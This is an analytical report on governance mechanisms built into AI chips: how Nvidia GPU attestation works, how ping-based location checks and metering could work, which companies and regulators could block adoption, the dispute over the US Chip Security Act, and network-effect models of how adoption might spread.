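# Adoption of governance mechanisms built into AI chips: the actors, the network effects and the record of earlier security hardware

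## The mechanisms and what counts as adopting them

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure that let someone check or enforce rules about the chip's use. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic operations. The chips discussed here are AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models in data centres. Most work on these mechanisms concerns the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Some mechanisms would need new chip hardware. Others may need only a software or firmware update that puts the chip's existing security features to a new use, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

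Much of the interest in these mechanisms comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. At the end of 2024 its officials had no reliable way to learn who held a chip once it had gone abroad, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one reported case a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

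Inspectors can also check the wrong machines. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment already on its way to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the case to show what inspectors have to guard against. A secret stored in a chip is much harder to move to another machine than a sticker.

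### One exchange with a chip

A customer who rents an Nvidia H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, may want proof that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Nvidia publishes only part of how this verification works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its drivers.

The proof depends on two linked numbers, a private key that its holder uses to sign messages and a public key that anyone who has it can use to check the signatures. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device key, into fuses on the silicon, where only the chip's security hardware can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. When the chip starts, it first runs code that can't be altered, which accepts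 further firmware only if it carries a valid signature. The chip then combines its fused secret with a fingerprint of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. Engineers call the small part that holds the secret the root of trust, because trust in everything else depends on it.

The customer's checking program, called the verifier, then sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge. The chip includes the number in a report, signs the report with the attestation key and returns it. Without the random number, a cheat could record one good report and replay it indefinitely, so the system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) issues a new number in every round. The H100's report has 64 entries, each containing a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. A hash is a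 short code that changes if anything in the original changes.

The verifier checks the signature by following a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It keeps its own copy of the root certificate so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one, and it checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It also fetches from another Nvidia server the hashes that unmodified firmware should produce and compares them with the hashes the chip reported. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. A signed statement about a device's identity or software that another party can verify in this way is called an attestation.

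Every step of that check depends on Nvidia. Intel runs its own verification service, but for Nvidia GPUs it forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and issues no result when that service is down. A regulator who checked chips this way would have to trust Nvidia as well as the chip.

Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, in which customers who don't trust a machine's operator run work in a hardware-protected area that the operator cannot read, with attestation to prove it. In governance, the chip's owner may be the one who cheats, and the owner has physical access to the chip and as much time as an attack takes. Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, from the threats that the design covers.

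### Four functions and how ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Four functions cover most of the proposed on-chip mechanisms.

Location verification narrows down where a chip could be. The version closest to use is ping-based. Servers at known locations send the chip challenges, and the time its signed reply takes to arrive shows the farthest away it could be. Satellite positioning is more precise, but data-centre buildings tend to block the signal, and an attacker can fake it for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

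Metering counts the computation that a chip performs. The chip would log clock cycles or arithmetic operations and sign the total. A regulator could add up the totals from the thousands of chips used to train a large model and compare the sum with a legal threshold, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers could leave some chips out of the report, so O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify which chips a cluster contains.

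Operating licences that expire allow enforcement as well as checking. Each licence is a signed message that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. A meter tracks that work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its operator obtains a new licence. In a design from the research organisation RAND that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance. The licence names the chip, so it will not work on another, and carries a number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the operator cannot reuse an old one.

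Proof of what software ran extends attestation from the firmware to the customer's own workloads. A developer might show a regulator that a certain safety test gave a certain result, or that a training run did not use a prohibited dataset, without handing over the model or the data.

Ansari's scale has four grades. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. None of the four functions is graded "currently deployable" in its on-chip form.

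| Function | What chips on sale already have | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A device key that can sign timed replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong resistance to tampering |
| Metering | Performance counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its chips; AI chips have no licence for computation as such | Requires R&D |
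| Proof of what software ran | Attestation of firmware and of software loaded at launch | Near-term where it builds on commercial attestation; requires R&D for claims about a training run |

An H100 already meters its own operations, but software can reach the counters through the firmware, and they were not designed to stop an owner from lowering the count. The chip seems to have room for more secure metering. One published design uses up to 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in all, on a chip that has 80 billion. Time is the larger obstacle. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the report that introduced the idea of on-chip governance, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the security features well enough. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread widely, because replacing the chips already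 in use takes that long.

Two of the grades already look somewhat dated. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working prototype of ping-based location checks on H100s, which puts the software version close to Ansari's top grade. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the main limit on proof of software was that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. It now does, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran it on eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when running models and 10 to 13 per cent when training them. The tests used only one machine and assumed that the protected area was secure. A frontier training run uses a great many machines, so the harder claims about training are still at the research stage.

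### Distance from delay

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a server at a known place (a landmark, in the usual term) sends a challenge and receives the signed reply 10 ms later. The signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip lies no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the server. In general, if *R* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *s* is the time that the chip spends on producing the signature, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

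*D* = 200 × (*R* − *s*) / 2

A verifier who does not know *s* can set it to zero, which makes the limit looser but still valid. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Nearly all network problems add delay. Packets wait in queues and take detours. IAPS cites one route from Moscow to New York that covers 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart. An owner can also add delay on purpose. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method suits anti-smuggling work, where the verifier mainly wants to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country. For example, Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul. If a chip answers a server in Seoul within 6 ms, it is not in Qingdao, but if it takes 10 ms, it might be, and the verifier can't clear it.

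That rule disadvantages honest owners with poor connections. IAPS quotes an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, which shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 km of each other, a limit greater than the distance between any two points on Earth. Looser limits can still be useful. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a trial in which the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, yet the measurements excluded nine of eleven false locations around the world.

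Both IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could shorten reply times by renting private fibre, which avoids congestion and detours. This would fool a scheme that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the speed of light in fibre. Radio and satellite links might fool even the second scheme, because their signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who wants a limit guaranteed by physics has to use that figure, and the same 10 ms round trip then allows a distance of up to 1,500 km.

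A stolen key is more serious, because the limit applies to whatever device holds the key. An attacker who copies it into a decoy beside the landmark can take the real chip anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which affect the order in which its parts finish a race. On 24 Nvidia H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two. But a run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel list such speed-ups as a risk that further work must rule out, and for now the key remains the practical choice.

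### Present, enabled, checked, relied on

Adopting a function like this can mean four different things. The function is *present* when the chip contains it. It is *enabled* when the owner has switched it on or installed the software it needs. It is *checked* when someone other than the owner verifies the output. It is *relied on* when a decision depends on the result, for example when BIS refuses an export licence because of it or a customer will not send data to a machine that fails.

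In December 2025, Nvidia was building software that would estimate a chip's location by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) noted that operators would have to install the software themselves, and Nvidia called it opt-in. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. The owner installs a small program on each machine, which collects attestation evidence daily or on demand. Nvidia's verification service compares this evidence with the expected values, and the owner's dashboard shows a pass or fail. Nvidia's launch announcement describes inventory, health checks and integrity, but does not mention using timing to estimate location.

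Every Hopper and Blackwell GPU has a device key, so attestation is "present" in 100 per cent of both generations. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, even though Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives identical steps for Hopper and Blackwell. It covers only those Blackwell chips whose owners chose to install it. Nvidia checks these chips and returns the result to the owner, who may use it to find a faulty machine and need not show it to anyone else. Export enforcement does not rely on attestation from any Hopper or Blackwell chip. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still listed ping-based location checks among the methods not in use for verifying compliance with export controls.

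A function that is present but unused still has value, because a software update can enable it quickly if the key is already in the silicon. CNAS argued in 2024 that governments could require the security features first and leave them unused until a need arose. The number of chips with the function present is best read as an upper limit on adoption.

A regulator would learn more from coverage, the share of relevant computing power on which the mechanism is enabled and checked. Even if every owner took part, a ping-based mechanism would cover fewer chips than were sold, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method would therefore miss chips diverted in transit.

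A network effect occurs when the value of adopting something depends on how many others have adopted it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one. If the effect is strong enough, there may be a critical mass, a share of adopters above which adoption continues without further pressure.

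## Which actors have to adopt, and which can block

An actor can block an on-chip mechanism if the mechanism fails without it and nobody else can do its part. Nvidia has this power over its own chips, because nobody can check where one is if Nvidia withdraws the certificates for its keys. No telephone subscriber has a similar veto, since the network can do without any one of them. The mechanism also needs work from other actors, but their competitors could do it instead, so a refusal from one of them delays the scheme or makes it more expensive but does not stop it.

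The number of actors that can block adoption depends on the mechanism. Firmware-based location checks use the signing keys already in the chips, while tamper-resistant metering needs new circuits, and probably new packaging and a new server design to protect those circuits.

### From the designer to the data centre

Chip designers have to adopt first because they control the keys. Besides Nvidia, the main American designers are AMD, which also sells to outside customers, and Google and Amazon, which developed their tensor processing units (TPUs) and Trainium chips for their own data centres. For location checks, a designer would have to write and sign a firmware update and keep its certificate service running. The update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months, according to IAPS estimates in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.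 Willing owners can already run a crude version, since the demonstration on H100s used the chips' existing attestation feature. But they can't supply the update themselves, because only the designer can sign it. Metering is more work for the designer because it has to build the meter into a new chip, which takes years.

The designer's return is uncertain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators who can see where chips are may feel less need to extend export controls to more countries, which would leave designers with more customers. They add that governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls. The designer therefore pays now for a benefit that depends on a government's later decision. A more immediate possible gain is better enforcement of Nvidia's terms of service. Some customers have breached those terms by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's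 cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI, and a chip that reported its use would help Nvidia stop them.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most leading AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts its share of advanced chips at over 90 per cent in 2023. Across all kinds of chips, TSMC took 75 per cent of the revenue of pure-play foundries, companies that only make chips for others, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). That figure leaves out Samsung and Intel, which also make chips of their own.

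Location checks require nothing new from TSMC, since the keys are already put into chips during manufacture. A protected meter would need new circuits and perhaps an extra packaging step, and packaging capacity already falls short of AI demand. TSMC would gain little from adding one. Designers can't easily have a leading chip made elsewhere, so TSMC has something close to a veto over metering, though it seems unlikely to refuse a large customer's design.

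TSMC could also refuse to make AI chips that lack the mechanism. That would work only if TSMC knew whose chips it was making. CSIS reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

The processor shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom platform for custom AI chips that has room for 12 stacks and more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon. A tamper-resistant covering might have to enclose all of it. The memory makers would not have to change anything if the meter sits entirely on the processor, but their cooperation would matter if a design also had to protect the data passing between processor and memory.

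Secure manufacturing steps can cost more than the circuits. In 2020, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon worked out what it would take to build in location tracking, with final programming and testing done in an isolated secure room. This would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, he says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, partly because Infineon would have had to guarantee minimum quantities and full use of the room. Infineon settled for putting a key in each chip at the factory. An extra $3 would hardly matter on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but a secure production line also has fixed costs, which would burden a small designer more than Nvidia.

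Server builders such as Super Micro fit the chips into machines and have no part in firmware checks. But a well-protected meter may need an enclosure that shows whether it has been opened, and O'Gara and colleagues also list a secure power source among the possible components. Several companies build servers around the same chips, so a chip designer can replace a builder that refuses.

Server companies' own inspections have not been a reliable substitute for on-chip checks. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a report that smugglers got banned chips past these inspections with the same trick as in the Malaysian case, then shipped them to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GeoComply sells location technology, and its paper argues for the bill of the same name. The bill, which is before the US Congress, would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are.

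The operator, usually a cloud company, decides next. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, run data centres around the world and offer many services. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips. For location checks, an operator has to install software, let its chips exchange messages with outside servers, and explain any failures. Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips cannot respond to a ping from those servers.

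An operator in a country that the US government only partly trusts has the most to gain from location verification. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification would let the United States ship more chips to such countries while making sure that none were diverted to its adversaries. An operator in Virginia gains much less from proving where its chips are. Any operator can block checks on its own chips by disconnecting them. A regulator can't prevent that remotely, but it can treat a missing response as a failed check.

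Most AI developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Location checks require nothing from a developer that rents, but metering requires it to declare which chips a training run used, and those chips may belong to several owners. In return, an honest developer could prove how much computation it used.

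Standards bodies can block adoption only if someone gives them that power. Without a common format, whoever verifies the chips has to handle attestation from Nvidia, Google and every other company separately, which is more work but possible. Transformer reports that in July 2025 several industry associations asked a House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. If legislation had to wait for a standard, any company able to delay the committee writing the standard could block the legislation.

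Someone also has to run the checks. IAPS estimates that location checks would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost may be lower, since the H100 demonstration ran on ordinary Google cloud servers. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars, so these sums are small in comparison.

A government then has to act on the results. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. BIS could make the scheme ineffective by ignoring the reports, even if it never opposed the scheme.

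| Actor | Location checks by firmware | Tamper-resistant metering |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | **Veto**: only it can sign the firmware and vouch for the keys | **Veto**: only it can put the meter in the chip |
| TSMC | Nothing new to do | **Near-veto**: few alternatives for leading chips |
| Memory makers | No part | Needed only if the design also protects the memory |
| Server builders | No part | Needed for the enclosure; replaceable |
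| Cloud company or neocloud | **Veto over its own chips**, unless silence counts as failure | **Veto over its own chips**, unless silence counts as failure |
| AI developer | No part | Must declare which chips a training run used |
| Standards body | Helpful; no veto unless a law waits for it | Helpful; no veto unless a law waits for it |
| Party that runs the checks | Needed; replaceable | Needed; replaceable |
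| Regulator | **Veto** over whether the result has consequences | **Veto** over whether the result has consequences |

### Seven companies, and what they leave out

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI measures this power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's specified peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

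Google and Amazon both design AI chips and own them, so the four American designers and the five hyperscalers are only seven companies. If all seven agreed, they could put a firmware mechanism on about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, provided that the chips have suitable keys. The estimates are rough, since most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. However, no plausible error would make the number of companies needed large.

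The rules would also affect few products. High-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023, according to research that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

The 70 per cent matters for metering because developers do much of their large-scale training there, but it is mostly the wrong part of the market for catching smugglers, whose chips tend to pass through shell companies and distributors in third countries. Epoch AI quotes a very uncertain estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million. The smuggled chips would then be half a per cent of it, so a location mechanism could cover 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power and still miss them all.

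The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share and Chinese companies' roughly 5 per cent leave about 24 per cent for neoclouds, AI developers with their own chips, such as xAI, and many smaller buyers. Adoption by this group would do the most against smuggling, but its agreement is the hardest to get. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18 per cent in all other countries, where a check on exported chips would likewise have most of its effect.

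Chinese designers are outside the seven. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. American firmware updates cannot be installed on Huawei chips, because Huawei holds the signing keys. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A location check would not detect these rentals either, because the rented chips are where their owners say they are.

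Resold chips create a different gap, because the first buyer may have agreed to run the checks but the next buyer has not. If the first buyer was a shell company, it may no longer exist by the time anyone asks it about the chips.

When a company designs chips and keeps them in-house, there is no sale to which a government or supplier could attach a condition. Google's TPUs were the largest such group at the end of 2025, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, or about a fifth of the world's total. Google designed and owned the chips and ran the data centres, so any check would have been done by Google on itself.

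This is changing fast. In one week of October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026). Shipments are also rising. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Those three months of shipments provide half as much computing power as all the TPUs that Google held at the end of 2025. Google, or a regulator, could attach a condition to every TPU that Google sells to an outside customer.

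### The dispute over feasibility

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act. The association's president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

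Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays. He said that in technical discussions about implementing the measures, the reaction from Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request for confirmation. The claim therefore rests on the memory of a lawmaker who wants the bill to pass.

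Foster seems to be right that an Nvidia chip can show roughly where it is if its owner cooperates. The keys are in the chips, the basic method has worked on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip is in.

The association's objection is broader than that, because it represents many companies and the bill would apply to whole classes of chips, including those whose owners want to cheat. A company can be sure of its ability to write the firmware and still not know how well the checks would work across millions of chips and bad connections, or against owners who rent private fibre. The association can fairly call the checks "untested" under those conditions, but "potentially infeasible" is much harder to defend for the basic function. A trial on several thousand chips, with some of the owners paid to cheat, would resolve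 more of the dispute than either side's statements have.

I would guess that feasibility is not what worries Nvidia most.

Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company answered that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer describes tracking and backdoors as the same problem from Nvidia's point of view, because either could lead overseas customers to stop trusting it. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an arm of the US government.

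Supporters reply that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's operation. It would not stop a company from adding one. A foreign buyer could reasonably still worry about what Washington might ask for next.

Six technology-tracking firms endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), but a mandate would create demand for what such firms sell. Their support is some evidence that the technology exists, but little that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

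### Who should run the checks

Whoever times the messages in a location check has most of the power over it. In some designs, the chip itself times its messages to servers at known places, called landmarks. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs security hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering that an owner could defeat this by putting the chip in a private data centre and setting up fake servers beside it. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it was a few milliseconds from a Google server. To prevent this, the real servers have to prove their identity. If the landmark does the timing instead, the owner gains nothing by faking one, but everyone has to trust the landmark's operator.

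The chip designer is the obvious candidate to verify where chips are. Nvidia already verifies its chips' attestations, so it could start sooner than anyone else. It also knows how long its chips take to sign a reply, so it can set a tighter limit on how far away a chip could be. Customers abroad may prefer reporting to a supplier over reporting to a US agency. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the bill's reliance on companies, rather than the government, to prove where the chips are as a strength.

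However, the designer earns money from sales that an honest check might stop. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", while prosecutors and journalists were documenting it. A checker with that view has little reason to investigate a missing reply. Google's position would be odder still, because it would be inspecting TPUs that it designed and owns, in its own data centres.

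Independent companies could run the landmarks. GeoComply proposes servers controlled by "trusted entities" in friendly countries. The servers would also ping one another to expose any that had been compromised. This removes the designer's conflict of interest but may create another if the operator being checked also chooses and pays the checker. BIS has no such conflict, but it is short of staff, and its involvement would confirm foreign buyers' fears. They might more readily accept a multilateral body. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes one similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would have to negotiate it first, so it could not provide checks in the next year or two.

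Splitting the work looks better than giving all of it to any one of these actors. The designer would keep certifying the keys, an independent company would run the landmarks, and BIS would receive reports of failed checks and audit a sample of the passed ones. The designer could still cheat by certifying a false device, but that would require deliberate forgery, whereas a designer that ran everything could miss violations simply by not checking for them.

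Burga argues that verification gives attackers little new to exploit, but that a remote shutdown function could create serious vulnerabilities. Burga adds that whoever controlled the function might use it unilaterally, even on the basis of inconsistent location data. Requiring several parties to agree would guard against unilateral use, but someone untrustworthy might still gain access.

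## How one adopter's choice changes the next one's

When a cloud company turns on attestation today, few of its customers ask to see the reports it produces. If many cloud companies turned it on, more customers might write software to read the reports, which would give the next company a stronger reason to turn it on too. Economists have modelled this kind of dependence between adopters for telephones, computers and payment cards. Much of what they found applies to AI chips, though some on-chip mechanisms work well with a single adopter.

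### Waiting for the others

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, list three ways a product can gain value as more people use it. A telephone gains directly, because each new subscriber is another person to call. A computer gains indirectly, because programmers write more software for popular machines. A car gains through servicing, because mechanics stock parts for common models. Attestation is most like the computer. Owners of H100s have no reason to send each other attestations, but they would all gain if more outside parties wrote software that accepted attestations.

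In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network of *y* users. Buyers have to choose before they know how large the network will be, so they act on what they expect. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which those expectations prove correct, and they find that the same product at the same cost can have several such outcomes. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the firm will dominate as a result.

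A product's network includes only the products that work with it. Total sales are highest when all firms' products are compatible with each other, but a firm with a large network would lose market share to smaller rivals by opening it to them. Large firms therefore tend to resist compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it. If this holds for AI chips, AMD should want a common attestation format more than Nvidia does.

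Katz and Shapiro also distinguish a common standard, which any participating firm can veto, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. Honeywell built an adapter in the 1960s, a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's. A verification service that read reports from Nvidia, AMD and Google and gave customers the results in one format would also be an adapter. No chipmaker could veto the format, but Nvidia would still have a veto over its own chips. Firms that gain from a common standard can pay the firm that loses not to veto it. Katz and Shapiro find that firms may still reject some worthwhile standards, because they ignore the part of the benefit that goes to buyers.

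Even firms that would all prefer a new standard may wait for one another. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this problem in 1985. Suppose that three cloud companies decide in turn whether to adopt a check. Each would gain if all three adopted it and would lose by adopting it alone. If the first two have adopted it, the third gains by adopting it too. The second company knows this, so it adopts the check if the first has. The first company can predict both decisions, so it adopts the check.

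That reasoning holds only if each company knows what the others want. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, note that the inertia in Farrell and Saloner's model comes from incomplete information. The first company may hold back if it suspects that the third dislikes the check, even though all three would have gained from adopting it. A public commitment by the third company could start adoption without changing anybody's costs.

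In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), the first users to switch to a new technology suffer disproportionately from being incompatible with everyone who has not. A cloud customer that accepted only attested chips today would have to turn down many working machines. Users can also switch too readily, because they take no account of those they leave behind. If most customers came to insist on attestation, owners of chips without a suitable key might struggle to rent them out.

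### A threshold in numbers

The numbers in this model are illustrations. Suppose that an actor adopts a mechanism if

*b* + 8*x* ≥ *c*

where *b* is the actor's own benefit, *x* is the share of actors already adopting and *c* is the cost of taking part. Actors differ in how much they gain on their own, and *b* is spread evenly from 0 to 4. The cost is a running cost, so an actor who regrets adopting can stop. In each round, everyone looks at the current share and decides again.

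Let *c* be 6. With no adopters, even the keenest actor gets only 4, which is less than *c*, and stays out. If half have adopted, the network adds 4, so every actor whose own benefit is at least 2 adopts. That is half of the actors, so the share stays at 50 per cent, but a small change in either direction grows. If the share starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 30, then 10, then zero, and if it starts at 60 per cent, it rises to 70, then 90, then 100.

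If the current share of adopters is *x* and the cost is *c*, the next round's share is 2*x* + 1 − *c*/4, kept between 0 and 1. The threshold is (*c* − 4)/4, so each unit cut from the cost lowers it by 25 percentage points.

| Cost *c* | Threshold | What happens from a start of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 30 → 10 → 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 30 → 35 → 45 → 65 → 100 |
| 4 | None | 30 → 60 → 100 |

At a cost of 4, the keenest actor breaks even alone, and any start, however small, doubles in each round until everyone has joined.

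With a cost of 6, full adoption would leave every actor better off by at least 2, yet nobody adopts first. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. The remedies they list change different terms of the inequality. A subsidy lowers *c*. A useful feature sold with the mechanism or a fine for staying out raises *b*. A rule that binds only some actors raises *x* directly, and the others may then follow.

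Others may also not follow. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates in 2006, when there were 40 million registered names under .com alone. Beyond merchants and banks, most sites had not adopted it. HTTPS is now the norm on the web, but not because of the card companies' rule.

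The threshold also depends heavily on how the network benefit grows with adoption. Under the term 8*x*, every adopter adds the same amount. Ozment and Schechter use a logarithmic curve, taken from Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, on which early adopters add most of the value. If the benefit follows that curve and still reaches 8 at full adoption, the threshold at a cost of 6 falls from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. There seems to be no published measurement of the curve for AI chips, so any claim that governance mechanisms must be on 30 or 60 per cent of chips before they spread on their own rests on a guess about its shape.

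### When one designer can cross the threshold alone

A chip designer can move a large part of the market at once by shipping a firmware update with the function switched on, whereas telephone subscribers join one at a time. Suppose the designer has 60 per cent of the market, its customers are typical in how much they gain, and all of them leave the function on. Adoption is then above the 50 per cent threshold for a cost of 6. Of the remaining actors, 70 per cent find it worth joining, which brings the total to 88 per cent, and the rest join in the next round.

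The designer may need less than half the market. The 50 per cent threshold assumes that disappointed adopters can leave. If the designer keeps the function on whatever happens, adoption cannot fall below the designer's own share, and that share only has to be large enough to attract the keenest outsider. This outsider, with a benefit of 4, joins once the network adds 2, which takes a share of 25 per cent, half the earlier threshold. If a designer with 30 per cent of the market made this commitment, adoption would rise to 37, 47, 61, 80 and finally 100 per cent.

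Putting the function in the chip and leaving owners to enable it has much less effect. If only half of the larger designer's customers switch it on, the share is 30 per cent. Those customers can switch it off again, and at a cost of 6 they do. Nvidia is roughly in this position with Fleet Intelligence, its opt-in monitoring service.

Incompatible formats can also undo adoption. Suppose the designer with 60 per cent uses a format that only its own checking service can read. Its customers' network can then never exceed 60 per cent, which caps the network benefit at 4.8. The least keen 30 per cent of them would rather leave, which lowers the benefit for the others, and adoption falls to zero unless the designer forbids leaving. Adoption falls faster in its rivals' smaller network. With one common format, the same actors could have sustained full adoption at the same cost.

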